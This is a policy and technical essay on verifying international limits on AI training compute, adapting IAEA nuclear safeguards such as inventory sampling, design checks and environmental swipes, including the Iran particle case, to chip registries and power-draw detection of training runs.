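The closest nuclear model for a list of chips is the physical inventory listing. The operator of a nuclear facility counts and measures all the material there and lists each material's type, quantity, exact location and form (pellets, powder, gas or solution), along with any changes since the last report. IAEA analysts check whether the listed amounts agree with the records of what has entered and left the facility.

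Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examined 24 tools that the agency uses to evaluate states, looking for one counterpart to each in AI model development and another in computing hardware. She grouped the tools by whether their information comes from the state itself, the agency's own inspections, or other sources such as news reports and trade data. She judged how technically complex each counterpart would be, whether it would need cooperation between countries, who would want to introduce it, and whether that could happen within about a year.

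Her counterpart to the inventory listing is a hardware inventory report. A developer or data center operator would confidentially send a central authority a list of all the hardware at a site, including chips, processors, memory, storage, networking and cooling. She rates the report's near-term feasibility as low because no such authority exists, and without one nobody can compel a company to report. She gives a high rating to a public database of news, patents and shipping data, which researchers could build without anyone's permission. She rates voluntary reporting by AI companies between the two.

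The low rating therefore reflects politics more than technology. Operators already need to know what hardware they own in order to repair and insure it. If the United States and China agreed on Daley's rule, their joint secretariat would be the authority that Krawec says is missing, and the inventory report would become one of the easier parts to introduce.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, already lets some approved data centers abroad receive chips under a general authorization if they keep inventory logs and report twice a year (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*). For other buyers, the bureau's records show how many chips exporters have shipped over time but not how many are at a site today.

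A hardware list doesn't show how the chips are being used. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a simple registry in which operators would also record each workload's type, size, model and project. An operator could probably falsify this registry, because nobody would rerun the workloads to check it. Compute accounting needs both the hardware list and the workload records, since the chips determine how much work the site could have done.

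### How many chips to check

Inspectors cannot examine 100,000 chips by hand, so they would check a random sample. Suppose the operator declares *N* chips, of which *d* are missing or false, and inspectors check *n*. Any one false entry escapes the sample with probability 1 − n/N. If the entries escape independently, the chance *b* that all of them do is

b = (1 − n/N)^d

and solving for *n* gives the number of checks:

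n = N(1 − b^(1/d))

The IAEA uses a formula of this kind for nuclear material. Krieger and Burr's *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* describes the agency's version as an approximation of an exact formula. Inspectors do not check the same item twice, so the checks are not quite independent, and the simple version above slightly overstates the chance of missing every false entry. Inspectors who use it therefore check a few more items than they need.

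The formula gives the following results for 100,000 declared chips and an accepted 5% chance of missing every false entry. The last column shows how long the missing chips would take to complete the 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP training run from the earlier example.

| Missing or false chips | Checks needed | Time for those chips to complete the example run |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30 | 100 days |
| 2,700 | 110 | About 1 year |
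| 1,000 | 300 | Nearly 3 years |
| 100 | 2,950 | 27 years |

Detecting a smaller number of missing chips takes many more checks, but a run on fewer chips also takes longer. If the governments care only about runs that take a year or less, 110 checks are enough at this site. Detecting 100 missing chips would take nearly 3,000 checks, and a run on so few chips would take longer than anyone would wait.

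Nuclear inspectors have to check a much larger share of items. They set *d* at the number of items that together contain a significant quantity, which for plutonium is 8 kilograms. If a store holds 100 containers with 2 kilograms in each, *d* is four and the formula requires 53 checks, more than half of the containers. Chip inspectors have to check only about one chip in 900, because a diverter needs thousands of chips to do anything that matters.

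An operator could respond by taking a few chips from each of many sites. Taking 135 from each of 20 sites this size would again total 2,700. If inspectors made 110 checks at only one site, they would have a 14% chance of finding a missing chip, but 110 checks at every site would raise the chance of finding at least one to 95%. Inspectors therefore have to check the same fraction at every site rather than assume that one data center represents the rest.

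### When the chip on the shelf is a fake

The formula assumes that inspectors recognize every false item they check. If they recognize only half, they need about twice as many checks, and if they recognize none, no sample is large enough.

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to send AI servers to China without the required licenses. *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the announcement from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers and that the group sent large numbers of them on to China. Prosecutors also allege that the group set out thousands of "dummy" servers, which were nonworking replicas, for inspections. They say a surveillance camera recorded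 two men using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers before a visit by the US Commerce Department.

One of the three, a contractor, pleaded guilty to four counts in October, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). A co-founder of the company denies charges in the same case, Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*.

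If the allegations are true, an inspector who read only the labels could have checked every server in the warehouse and found nothing wrong. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether the equipment works and look for signs that someone has moved a label. Inspectors should also check the identity of the people showing them around, because the indictment alleges that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

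A stronger test, called attestation, uses the unique secret cryptographic key inside each advanced AI chip. An inspector's computer sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the computer checks the signature against a list of genuine chips. An empty box with a sticker on it would fail this test. Attestation is fast enough to cover every running chip, so inspectors could reserve hand checks for chips that are switched off. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers for a first screening and attestation for confirmation.

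But attestation depends on trusting whoever made the chip and its keys. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems for checks built into chips. Chinese and American inspectors might each reasonably doubt a signature from the other country's chips.

Avellar and Grunewald also propose spot checks in which an authority would pick serial numbers at random from a central registry and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby embassy or trade office. Staff there would examine each chip and return it. An owner whose chips were in another country would struggle to meet the deadline.

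They expect little disruption, because data centers already replace broken chips. In one study they cite, a US supercomputing center replaced about 0.45% of its 1,056 AI chips a year. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would replace 450 a year. A few return requests would add little, but the 300 needed to detect that 1,000 chips were missing would increase removals by two-thirds. Returns therefore make more sense as an occasional test than as the main method of counting.

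### Chips that are not on the list

Sampling chips from a list can show whether its entries are correct but not whether it is complete, because a chip left off the list can't be sampled. To check completeness, inspectors have to start from a source other than the list.

Inspectors can look for unlisted chips by choosing a rack in the building and checking its chips against the list, rather than taking a serial number from the list and looking for the chip. If 1,000 unlisted chips stand among 100,000 listed ones, about 300 random checks of this kind give a 95% chance of finding at least one. The method works only if inspectors can choose from every rack, so they need to know that they have seen every room.

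Nuclear inspectors use design information verification to check that a facility matches its declared design. The state gives the IAEA plans showing the facility's purpose, capacity, layout and the route nuclear material takes through it. Inspectors visit to compare the building with the plans, and check again during the facility's life because the owner may alter it. Design reviews predate the NPT. The agency's safeguards document of the 1960s required one as early as possible and another before any significant modification, though the agency could ask only for the minimum information it needed.

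To look for a hidden room, inspectors can add up the dimensions of a building's rooms and compare the total with its outside dimensions. They can follow pipes, ducts and cables to see whether any lead into a space that the plans do not show. They can also record the shape of a room with a laser scanner, so that software can detect a new wall or opening at the next visit.

In a data center, inspectors would compare the halls with the floor plans and follow the electrical supply from the grid connection to the racks. A server with eight Nvidia H100-generation chips uses about 10 kilowatts, so 100,000 declared chips use about 125 megawatts. Another 10,000 undeclared chips would need 12.5 megawatts and more than 300 racks at four servers per rack. An operator would find it hard to hide the cabling and cooling for them from inspectors who had the plans and could open every door.

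A hidden room with 1,000 chips would be much harder to find. The chips would fit into 32 racks, or 14 of the newer racks that hold 72 chips each, and would add only about 1% to the site's power demand. Inspectors could mistake that increase for normal variation or an inefficient cooling system. But they would have nearly three years to find the room before its chips finished the example run.

Inspectors would learn most by visiting during construction, before walls and floors cover the cables. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) lists the agency's separate guides on how to design reactors, enrichment plants and other nuclear facilities with safeguards in mind. Data center builders would need similar guidance, for example on where to put meters so that no cable can bypass them. An agreement would also need rules for rooms that an operator rents to customers, since a tenant may keep a room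 locked without having anything to hide.

Inspectors can also compare suppliers' deliveries with what a country has declared. Suppose factories have delivered 500,000 chips to a country, and declared sites, exports and scrapped chips account for 480,000. The registry would show that 20,000 chips are missing and list their serial numbers. A single registry would also show if two sites claimed the same chip, which could expose an operator who put copied serial numbers on replicas.

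Avellar and Grunewald rate checks of such paper trails as low in effectiveness and expect them to work only against evaders with low or moderate skill. A chip can pass from its designer to a server builder, then to one of a few large distributors and finally to one of many small resellers. Each company in this chain can forge documents or hide behind another company.

Their assessment concerns one government following its exports through foreign companies. An agreement between governments could start at the factories, which are few and very large. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests inspecting chip factories and perhaps monitoring them continuously, as well as visiting data centers. But both countries would have to open their factories, and Taiwan, which makes most of Nvidia's chips, would have to cooperate too. Even then, the records would show only that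 chips were missing, and inspectors would still have to find the data center that held them.

### How chips differ from nuclear material

In some ways chips are easier to account for than uranium. A plant that handles uranium as a powder or liquid cannot measure it exactly, and some of it sticks to the pipes or leaves as waste. The book inventory is the last physical count, adjusted for everything that has since come in or gone out. The IAEA compares it with a new physical count and calls the difference "material unaccounted for." At a large plant this is rarely zero, and analysts have to judge whether measurement error explains it.

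Chips are separate objects with serial numbers, so inspectors can count them exactly. Suppose a site had 100,000 chips at the last count, then received 12,000, sent 8,000 elsewhere and scrapped 450. The book inventory is 103,550. If inspectors find 103,500, the operator has to account for 50 specific missing chips. The discrepancy can't be a measurement error, although it could be a clerical one.

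The 450 scrapped chips are a weak point, because an operator could report working chips as broken and move them elsewhere. If it doubled its reported failures, it would gain 450 chips a year, and after six years it would have the 2,700 needed for a one-year run. Inspectors could prevent this by requiring operators to keep broken chips under seal until someone has tested or destroyed them. Nuclear accounts similarly have separate entries for waste that the operator measures and then discards, and for waste that it keeps in storage.

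Chips also go out of date, whereas uranium enriched decades ago is still usable in a weapon. Operators replace AI chips every few years because newer ones do more work for the same electricity, so a secret stock of chips loses some of its value as it ages. Replacement also creates work for inspectors. A site that renews its chips every four years replaces a quarter of its inventory annually, and the old chips may go to buyers who are harder to track.

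Total chip counts can mislead when a site has chips of different ages. INFCIRC/153 deals with the same problem for uranium of different enrichments by using a unit called the effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, effective kilograms are the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so 100 kilograms at 20% counts as 4 effective kilograms and 100 kilograms at 90% counts as 81. An AI agreement could weight chips by peak performance. Nvidia's A100 chip from 2020 can do about a third as much training arithmetic per second as its H100 from 2022, so 3,000 A100s would count as roughly 1,000 H100s.

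Inspectors can fairly easily confirm that chips are out of use. AI chips need racks, cooling and network equipment to run, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that a pile of chips on a table is visibly not training anything. Inspectors could count such chips, seal them in a container and check the seal at each visit. The operator could break the seal and use the chips again, but inspectors would find the broken seal at their next visit.

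The greater difficulty is the number of chips already in the world. Manufacturers ship millions of AI chips a year, and they sold many before any international registry existed. The first declaration would have to cover these existing chips, using sales records that were not designed for this purpose. If a country had 5 million chips and inspectors could account for 99% of them, the remaining 50,000 could complete the example run in 20 days.

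## Environmental sampling and the traces a computation leaves

By the time inspectors learn that material or chips are missing from the records, someone may already have used them. Nuclear inspectors can often still find out what happened, because work with uranium or plutonium leaves microscopic particles on nearby surfaces. In environmental sampling, the IAEA collects dust and other traces and analyzes them for signs of nuclear material or activities. A training run leaves traces too, but most of them disappear when the chips stop, and the operator can erase most of the rest.

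### How inspectors take and analyze a swipe

The method dates from the 1990s, when inspectors could not take their usual samples at a nuclear facility in Iraq because bombing had destroyed it. According to the IAEA's *Swipe Check*, they instead wiped the damaged equipment with cotton towels, which picked up uranium of every grade from depleted to highly enriched.

Inspectors now carry a sealed kit from the agency's clean laboratory at Seibersdorf, Austria, and open it only where they are going to sample. It contains two pairs of latex gloves, six to ten cotton cloths and some plastic bags. Wagman's *Life cycle of a sample* also lists "pre-inspection check samples". For these, inspectors wipe a cloth over themselves and their equipment before they start, because they visit many nuclear plants and can carry particles on their clothes. If the laboratory finds the same kind of particle on that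 cloth as on a cloth used to wipe a wall, the inspectors may have brought it in.

Inspectors wipe surfaces in several places, bag each cloth separately and send the set to the laboratory. During the negotiations on the Protocol, Algeria asked for three samples each time: one for the agency, one for the state, and a control in case of contamination or a dispute. Rosenthal and colleagues recount that the IAEA secretariat replied that it already did this.

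At Seibersdorf, staff replace each sample's label with a code that hides the country and site it came from. They screen the samples for radioactivity and send them to qualified laboratories in member states, along with blind control samples that test the laboratories' accuracy. In 2017 both Russia and the United States had laboratories in this network, so scientists in either country could analyze a swipe without knowing whose building it came from.

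The laboratories look mainly at isotopes, which are forms of the same element with different weights. About 0.7% of the atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest are uranium-238. A higher share of uranium-235 means someone has enriched the material, and a lower share usually means the material is left over from enrichment. Uranium-236 is almost absent from nature. It forms when uranium-235 absorbs a neutron, so its presence suggests some of the uranium has been in a reactor.

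Laboratories can examine individual particles or measure the whole cloth at once, which is called bulk analysis. The agency always uses particle analysis and often adds bulk analysis, which is more sensitive but gives only an average, according to the IAEA's *How Environmental Sampling Helps Verify the Peaceful Use of Nuclear*. If a cloth held 99 particles of natural uranium and one of the same size enriched to 90%, the average would be about 1.6%, which looks like slightly enriched uranium. Particle analysis would find the one particle of weapons-grade material.

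The instruments can detect less than a trillionth of a gram of uranium or plutonium. A trillionth of a gram of uranium still contains about 2.5 billion atoms.

The IAEA analyzed about 400 environmental samples a year in the late 2010s. By 2021 it had collected around 15,000, from more than 450 locations in 84 countries. It reports that its inspectors collected 600 in 2023, or roughly one for every five field verifications that year.

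### Wide-area sampling

A swipe tests a single location. Article 9 of the Protocol also provides for wide-area sampling, in which inspectors would collect air, water, soil or vegetation at a set of places to look for undeclared nuclear work across a region. Before the agency can ask for access to do this, its Board must approve the technique and the procedures for using it, and the agency must consult the state.

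The secretariat's first draft would have allowed wide-area sampling anywhere, without a stated purpose. Mexico considered this excessive, and China objected that the technique was unproven. European states doubted its value on a continent where borders are close together and rivers run through several countries. Germany then proposed requiring Board approval for it. Belgium questioned whether a binding text should contain provisions with unknown implications, but the United States answered that treaties often provide for future possibilities.

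The Board appears never to have given its approval. Rosenthal and colleagues still described it as a future step in 2010, and the agency's public record shows no decision since. If the Board did approve, Congress would receive a description of the approved methods and an assessment of how well they detect nuclear activities, under Section 8151 of the U.S. Code. Negotiators of an AI agreement might be tempted to settle a dispute over an unproven method in the same way, by leaving its approval for later, but the delay in the nuclear case has so far lasted almost 30 years.

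### The uranium particles in Iran

In January 2018, Israel seized a secret archive of Iranian nuclear files from a warehouse in Tehran. That September, it said publicly that a second warehouse, in the city's Turquzabad district, was used to store nuclear equipment and material. Iran had begun emptying the site that summer, according to *Uranium Particles Found in Iran* (2019), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute. From early November, satellite images showed the ground being scraped and landscaped.

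Inspectors took samples there in February 2019. They found several kinds of man-made particles, including processed natural uranium, slightly depleted uranium, and low-enriched uranium containing uranium-236, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Iran reportedly said at first that the particles came from scrapped equipment used at its Gchine uranium mine and mill. IAEA officials replied that the uranium was more refined than anything the mill produced.

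The agency believes Iran ran a secret pilot plant at Varamin from 1999 to 2003. The plant processed uranium ore into oxide and made small amounts of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants use as a gas. Iran demolished most of the buildings in 2004, but inspectors who took samples in August 2020 still found particles consistent with this work. The agency also thinks that containers from Varamin ended up at the warehouse in Turquzabad, although the activities at Varamin cannot explain all the types of particles found there.

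Marivan was an outdoor site for testing explosives. According to Albright, Burkhard and Stricker's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (2025), Iran hastily razed a support area there after the agency first asked for access in 2019. Inspectors who came in August 2020 could not enter the control bunker, which Iran later demolished. The samples they took at the site contained particles of depleted uranium.

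Iran's clean-up did succeed at a fourth location, Lavisan-Shian, which it had levelled in 2003 and 2004. Inspectors visited in June 2004, but Iran had cleared the site so thoroughly that they could take no useful samples, and it refused to let them examine the rubble it had removed. In 2021 the agency decided that another visit would be pointless.

The questions about the other sites remained open for years. The Board passed two resolutions demanding answers in 2022 and two more in 2024. In 2023, Iran offered a possible explanation for the depleted uranium at Marivan, and the agency stopped treating that matter as outstanding, though it did not change its view of the explosive experiments. Iran said it had "exhausted all its efforts" to find the origin of the particles at Varamin and Turquzabad, and that neither place had hosted any nuclear activity or storage.

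On May 31, 2025, the agency concluded that Iran had run a structured, undeclared nuclear program until the early 2000s. According to The Jakarta Post's *IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran* (2025), Iran then kept nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment from the program at Turquzabad between 2009 and 2018. The agency found that Iran had failed to declare material and activities at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. It clearly relied on much more than swipe samples, because that list includes the one site without useful samples and leaves out Marivan, where inspectors did find particles.

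On June 12, 2025, the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement because Iran had repeatedly failed since 2019 to cooperate fully and promptly over undeclared material and activities. A year later, the Board regretted that Iran had still not put this right in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of United Nations* (2026), a resolution that passed by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions. In November 2026, Iran told the agency that talks on resuming inspections could not proceed under the threat of American attack, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is* (2026).

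More than six years passed between the first swipe at Turquzabad and the Board's finding. The agency could wait that long because its evidence did not degrade.

### What particles leave open

The particles proved that uranium had been at the three sites, but not how much, since a few grains could come from a kilogram or a ton. The agency learned about quantities through accounting. It compared Iran's records of old uranium metal experiments with its own measurements and found that an amount was missing that measurement errors could not explain. In June 2025, Grossi acknowledged in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* that the agency could not determine whether the material from the undeclared sites was still outside safeguards.

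Dating a particle is also difficult. Laboratories can sometimes estimate its age, meaning the time since the material was last purified. For uranium, they can compare the amount of uranium-234 with the amount of thorium-230 it decays into. A trillionth of a gram of natural uranium contains about 140,000 atoms of uranium-234, and only about eight of them decay in 20 years. Weapons-grade uranium contains far more uranium-234, so the same weight would produce about 1,400 thorium atoms in that time. In 2025 the agency's laboratory and its partners were still developing this technique for uranium particles, according to the IAEA. Even an exact age would not show when the material arrived at the site, which might have been years after purification.

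A swipe also covers only the spot the cloth touched, so a clean result from one room is weak evidence about the next. Inspectors also cannot tell from a particle who left it. Iran responded to the 2025 findings by saying that its security authorities had discovered signs that the contamination involved sabotage or a malicious act. Isotope ratios alone cannot rule that out. The agency's case was stronger because it could compare the samples with satellite images, the movements of containers and Iran's changing explanations.

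### Four properties of a useful trace

Uranium particles are good evidence partly because the staff at Varamin could not process uranium without shedding some of it. The particles also persist, and at Varamin they lasted for 16 years after most of the buildings were demolished.

The traces nuclear work leaves are specific to the activity. Enriched uranium does not get into a warehouse from ordinary soil, and its isotopes narrow down the kind of work that produced it. Depleted uranium is less conclusive because it has some non-nuclear uses, such as heavy shielding.

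Finally, inspectors who can get into a building can collect environmental samples even without logbooks, passwords or honest answers from the owner. Iran's false or missing explanations delayed the investigation but did not change what was on the swipe cloths.

### Traces of a training run

The table compares the physical and digital traces of a training run against these properties. "Specific" means the trace could help inspectors tell training from other work on the same chips.

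| Trace | Involuntary? | How long it lasts | Specific? | Available without the operator's records? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power draw | Yes | Until the job stops | Partly | Yes, with a meter |
| Heat | Yes | Minutes to hours | Hardly | Yes |
| Electromagnetic emissions | Yes | Until the job stops | Partly | Yes, with a receiver nearby |
| Network traffic | Yes | Until the job stops | Partly | Yes, with a tap on the right cables |
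| Data left in memory | Yes | Until overwritten or the power goes off | Yes | No |
| Data left in storage | Partly | Until the operator erases it | Yes | No |
| Logs | No | Until the operator erases them | Yes, if true | No |
| Wear on chips | Yes | Years | No | Yes, with the chip in hand |

Power draw is the most promising live signal, because a chip cannot compute without electricity and its demand varies with the work it does. Experiments are needed to establish how well inspectors can recognize training from that variation. The variation also ends when the job does, which is a problem for any test done afterward.

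Heat lasts a little longer. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so 10,000 chips drawing 12.5 megawatts give off about 12.5 megawatts of heat. Suppose their cooling system holds 500 cubic meters of water, which the chips have warmed by 10 degrees Celsius. If the system keeps removing heat at the same rate after the job stops, the water will return to its starting temperature in about 28 minutes. Inspectors who arrived two hours later would find the water cool, or warmed by a new job.

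Chips and their power supplies also emit weak radio waves as their currents change. These emissions can carry detailed information, and security researchers have used them to extract secret keys from nearby computers. But a receiver in a server hall would pick up thousands of chips at once, metal cabinets would block part of the signal, and the signal would disappear when the current stopped.

Network traffic can be more distinctive. In a typical large training run, the chips exchange their results after each step, which produces regular bursts on the cables between them. Most of this traffic never leaves the building, so an outside telephone company would not see it. Switches count the data passing through each port, but the operator can reset those counters.

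While a job runs, a chip's memory holds the weights and intermediate results, and an inspector could learn a great deal from them. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and can write more than 3,000 gigabytes per second, so the next job can overwrite everything in about a fortieth of a second. Switching off the power also clears the memory, usually within seconds or minutes.

Files on disk resemble the particles most closely. A deleted file often stays on a drive until other data overwrites it, and forensic examiners regularly recover data that the owner believed was gone. A training checkpoint normally includes running averages that the software uses to adjust each weight, which a server that only does inference doesn't need. Such a file would be good evidence of training, but not of where it took place, because files can be copied. Uranium can also be moved, as the containers from Varamin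 were.

An owner can remove the traces of a computation more completely than those of nuclear material. Iran spent months scraping soil at Turquzabad and failed to remove all the traces. An operator who encrypts its drives can make every file on them unreadable by erasing a 32-byte key, if no other copy exists. Careless operators would still leave evidence in backups, emails and employees' laptops, so inspectors should look there. But they could not conclude from a clean drive that nothing had happened, and they would need the operator's keys to read an encrypted one.

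Logs contain the information inspectors most want, including which job ran on which chips and when. But the operator's software writes them, and the operator can switch that software off or change what it writes.

Wear is the only trace in the table that is both involuntary and lasting. Electric current slowly shifts metal atoms in a chip's wiring, and the chip's transistors switch more slowly with age. Solid-state drives usually record their hours of use and the amount of data written to them, although an operator could replace a drive. Inspectors can't use these traces to tell training from inference, because both wear out the same parts. They also can't tell when the wear occurred, and its rate depends on temperature and voltage.

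Inspectors could still use wear to check a narrower claim. If an operator declares that 1,000 chips are unused spares, but the chips have aged as much as ones that have run for two years, the declaration is false. Inspectors would need measurements of the same chips from when they were new, and someone would first have to test how accurate the method is on AI chips.

No candidate has all four properties. Power, heat, emissions, traffic and memory signals disappear when the job ends, and the operator controls the stored files and logs. Wear on the chip remains, but it shows only that someone used the chip.

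Outside companies sometimes record a live signal for their own purposes. An electricity supplier that meters a site every 15 minutes collects about 35,000 readings a year, and the operator cannot edit them. Those readings could show that a supposedly empty building had been drawing 12 megawatts all spring. But they give only a total for the building and miss any power generated on site. They are also only as independent as the supplier, which a government hiding the run may control.

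### Another reason to enter and another first test

The lack of a lasting trace creates a legal problem as well as a technical one. The Protocol's rule that inspectors sample first at undeclared locations suits swipe samples, which are quick to take and reveal little about other business in the building, but no trace of a finished training run could serve the same purpose.

The negotiators gave the agency so little authority at these places partly because the committee accepted an argument from Germany and others that a government might lack the legal power to guarantee entry to private premises with no nuclear work. If a state cannot open a building, inspectors may still be able to detect uranium by sampling next door, because wind, vehicles and shoes carry particles outside. This would not work for a finished training run, which leaves no traces on neighboring land.

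A computing version would do better to base the right of entry on the duty to declare chips, since inspectors would then be looking for objects rather than evidence of a past computation. They could visit because of a batch of chips missing from the registry, an unexplained electricity connection, a satellite image or a witness. South Korea wanted to limit the IAEA to questions arising from the state's own information and from earlier visits. The secretariat objected that this would exclude public sources, and the proposal found no support. An AI inspectorate would also need to be free to use outside information, since a secret data center would not appear in any declaration.

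Inspectors could then start by measuring the building's electricity supply at the fence or the nearest substation. Suppose the supply cannot deliver more than 500 kilowatts. At 10 kilowatts for a server with eight chips, the building can power at most 400 chips, even if no power goes to cooling. Those chips would need almost seven years for a training run that 10,000 chips complete in 100 days. Inspectors could close the inquiry without going inside, much as they can when a swipe sample from a nuclear site comes back clean. If the supply was large enough for thousands of chips, they could ask to see what was using it, and the owner of a steel furnace could show them the furnace.

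This test also has gaps. The owner might have a generator or a second power cable, so inspectors would have to walk around the building to check. Several small sites could share one training run. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the power limit would have to fall over time.

The agreement should also name the electricity measurement in its text. The IAEA Board's power to approve new methods covers only declared locations. At undeclared ones, Article 6 requires the state's consent for anything beyond sampling, visual observation and radiation detectors. If the agreement used the same wording, a government with a secret data center could refuse the electricity measurement. Daley's joint secretariat would not remove that veto if both governments had to approve each new method, because the suspected government would be one of them.

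## Telling training from other work by its power use

A meter at the fence can measure how much electricity a building uses, but Daley's rule depends on what the chips use it for. Training and inference can draw similar amounts of power. They differ more in how their power use changes from second to second, which usually follows a regular rhythm in training but not in inference.

Inspectors would need to know how often this difference could mislead them. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reported that no published study gave false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. Four studies between June and November have since provided error rates, one for simulated buildings and three for real chips, but none tested detection at a real data center.

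### Why training has a rhythm

In a large training run, thousands of chips each compute on their own share of the data, then exchange results. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, a paper by Choukse, Warrier and colleagues from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, explains that computing takes much more power than exchanging results. Because the chips switch between the two together, the whole cluster's power demand swings up and down.

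The power swing repeats with every training step, at measured intervals of one second to tens of seconds, according to *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026). The paper gives an Nvidia H100's power draw as 700 watts when computing and about 100 watts when idle. Losses in the power supplies raise that difference of roughly 600 watts to 667 watts per chip at the grid, or almost 67 megawatts for 100,000 synchronized chips.

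Real swings may be smaller, and estimates of them vary widely. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that large clusters may shed 80–95% of their load in a fraction of a second. Ko and Zhu's *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) assumes a drop of about 30%, with computing taking up 55–80% of each cycle.

Inference has no such common cycle. Users send requests at different times, and some requests need far more work than others. The chips process each prompt in a short burst of heavy computing, then generate the reply one token at a time. Serving software adds new requests and removes finished ones at every step, so the load keeps changing. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes this variation as random, whereas the operator of a training run can anticipate many of the swings in its power use. Measured hour by hour, training looks like a steady industrial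 load because its chips run close to full power for days or months.

### What meters show at the building, the server and the chip

A meter must take at least two readings per cycle to detect a repeating pattern in power use, so a pattern that repeats every second during a training run requires at least two readings per second. An electricity supplier's 15-minute reading would average 900 of these cycles into one number. Faster meters show different things depending on where inspectors install them.

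| Place | Readings per second in recent studies | What they reveal | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building's grid connection | 2 to 30 | The combined rhythm of all the chips | Which chips or jobs caused it |
| Server | 1 to 10 | Average power of each chip or server, and often memory use and temperature | The phases within a fast training step |
| Chip's power cable | 200,000 to 10 million | The phases within a single step | What the other chips are doing |

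A meter at the gate could not give inspectors the detail in the last row. Cheerla and Yogarathnam (2026) explain in *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* that a chip can change its power draw within microseconds, but its power supply smooths the change. Demand at the building's connection takes roughly 50 milliseconds to rise or fall. They also warn that a meter there cannot always show why demand changed, because a reduction in computing can look the same as a switch to backup power.

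The rhythm reaches the grid. Dominion Energy, a utility in Virginia, has monitored a 100-megawatt AI training site for more than a year. In *When AI Data Center Dynamics Shift*, Mishra, Delaree and colleagues (2026) analyzed readings taken 30 times a second and found clear components at 0.4 hertz (one cycle every 2.5 seconds) and 0.8 hertz. Cheerla and Yogarathnam recount that the swings Dominion saw were at first mistaken for a grid stability problem.

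This is the best evidence that an outsider can see training in the power use of a real site. But the utility already knew the site was used for training, and Mishra and colleagues did not test whether their method could tell it from an inference site, so their work gives no detection or false-alarm rate. They also found that the pattern could change completely every few days as the operator changed its jobs and settings, so inspectors could not record it once and expect to recognize it a month later.

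### A detector for simulated buildings

In October, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) published *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, a test of automatic detection at the building level. They had no measured data from a large site, so they simulated all the power readings. They based the training load on Ko and Zhu's model and wrote their own model of inference. In each simulated building, either one large training run or inference accounted for 90% of the peak AI load. Eight small training and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) jobs shared the rest.

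The detector has to follow a rhythm that wanders. Every step waits for the slowest chip, so one overheated chip or congested cable can slow the whole run for minutes or hours. The detector divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. In each frame, it measures the strength of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz. It then calculates each frequency's contrast, which is the natural logarithm of its strength divided by the median strength in that frame. A path picks one frequency from each frame, and the detector searches for the path with the highest score:

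score = (sum of the contrasts along the path − number of frequency steps the path jumps) ÷ number of frames

A training run scores high because one strong frequency in its power use persists or changes slowly. In inference, the best path only connects random peaks, and its score drops each time it jumps between them. One simulated inference trace scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

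Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of five-minute traces without the large training run would raise a false alarm. They tested 200 traces of each kind. The detector detected every training run when the rhythm was steady or wandered moderately, and 96% when it wandered the most. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of steady runs, but only 23% of runs whose rhythm wandered by 0.4 hertz.

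An ordinary meter could be good enough, but it has to take at least two readings per second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading per second, or with one-second averages, detection fell to about a third.

A 1% false-alarm rate would be too high if inspectors acted on every alarm. A day contains 288 five-minute traces, so a site running only its declared inference would raise about three false alarms daily. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also tried a statistical test that combines the traces and raises one alarm once enough evidence has built up. It gave three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days.

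All these rates depend on how closely the simulation resembles a real building. Published measurements give some support to the simulation's model of training power, but nobody has checked its model of inference power against real readings. If real inference is more regular than in the simulation, inspectors will see more false alarms. The detector also cannot follow training steps longer than about 3.3 seconds unless inspectors widen the search, and steps in measured runs can take tens of seconds.

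Detecting a run does not reveal its size either, and the power use of a small run that needs no declaration under Daley's rule also has a rhythm. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, a companion paper by the same three researchers, examines how much computation a power reading allows rather than the type of computation.

### Other work with the same rhythm

Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge their method's main limit: it can detect work that has the schedule of training, but it cannot show that anyone is training a model. To test this, they simulated several other loads and ran three classifiers (programs that sort readings into categories) on them. All three had perfectly separated ordinary simulated training from inference, and each had a false-alarm rate of 1% on ordinary inference.

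| Simulated load | Is it training? | Share of traces scored as training |
|---|---|---|
| Complete training steps whose results the software discards | No | 100% |
| Calculating changes to the weights without applying them | No | 97–100% |
| A repeating non-AI calculation with a similar cycle | No | 100% |
| A power controller that switches up and down | No | 100% |
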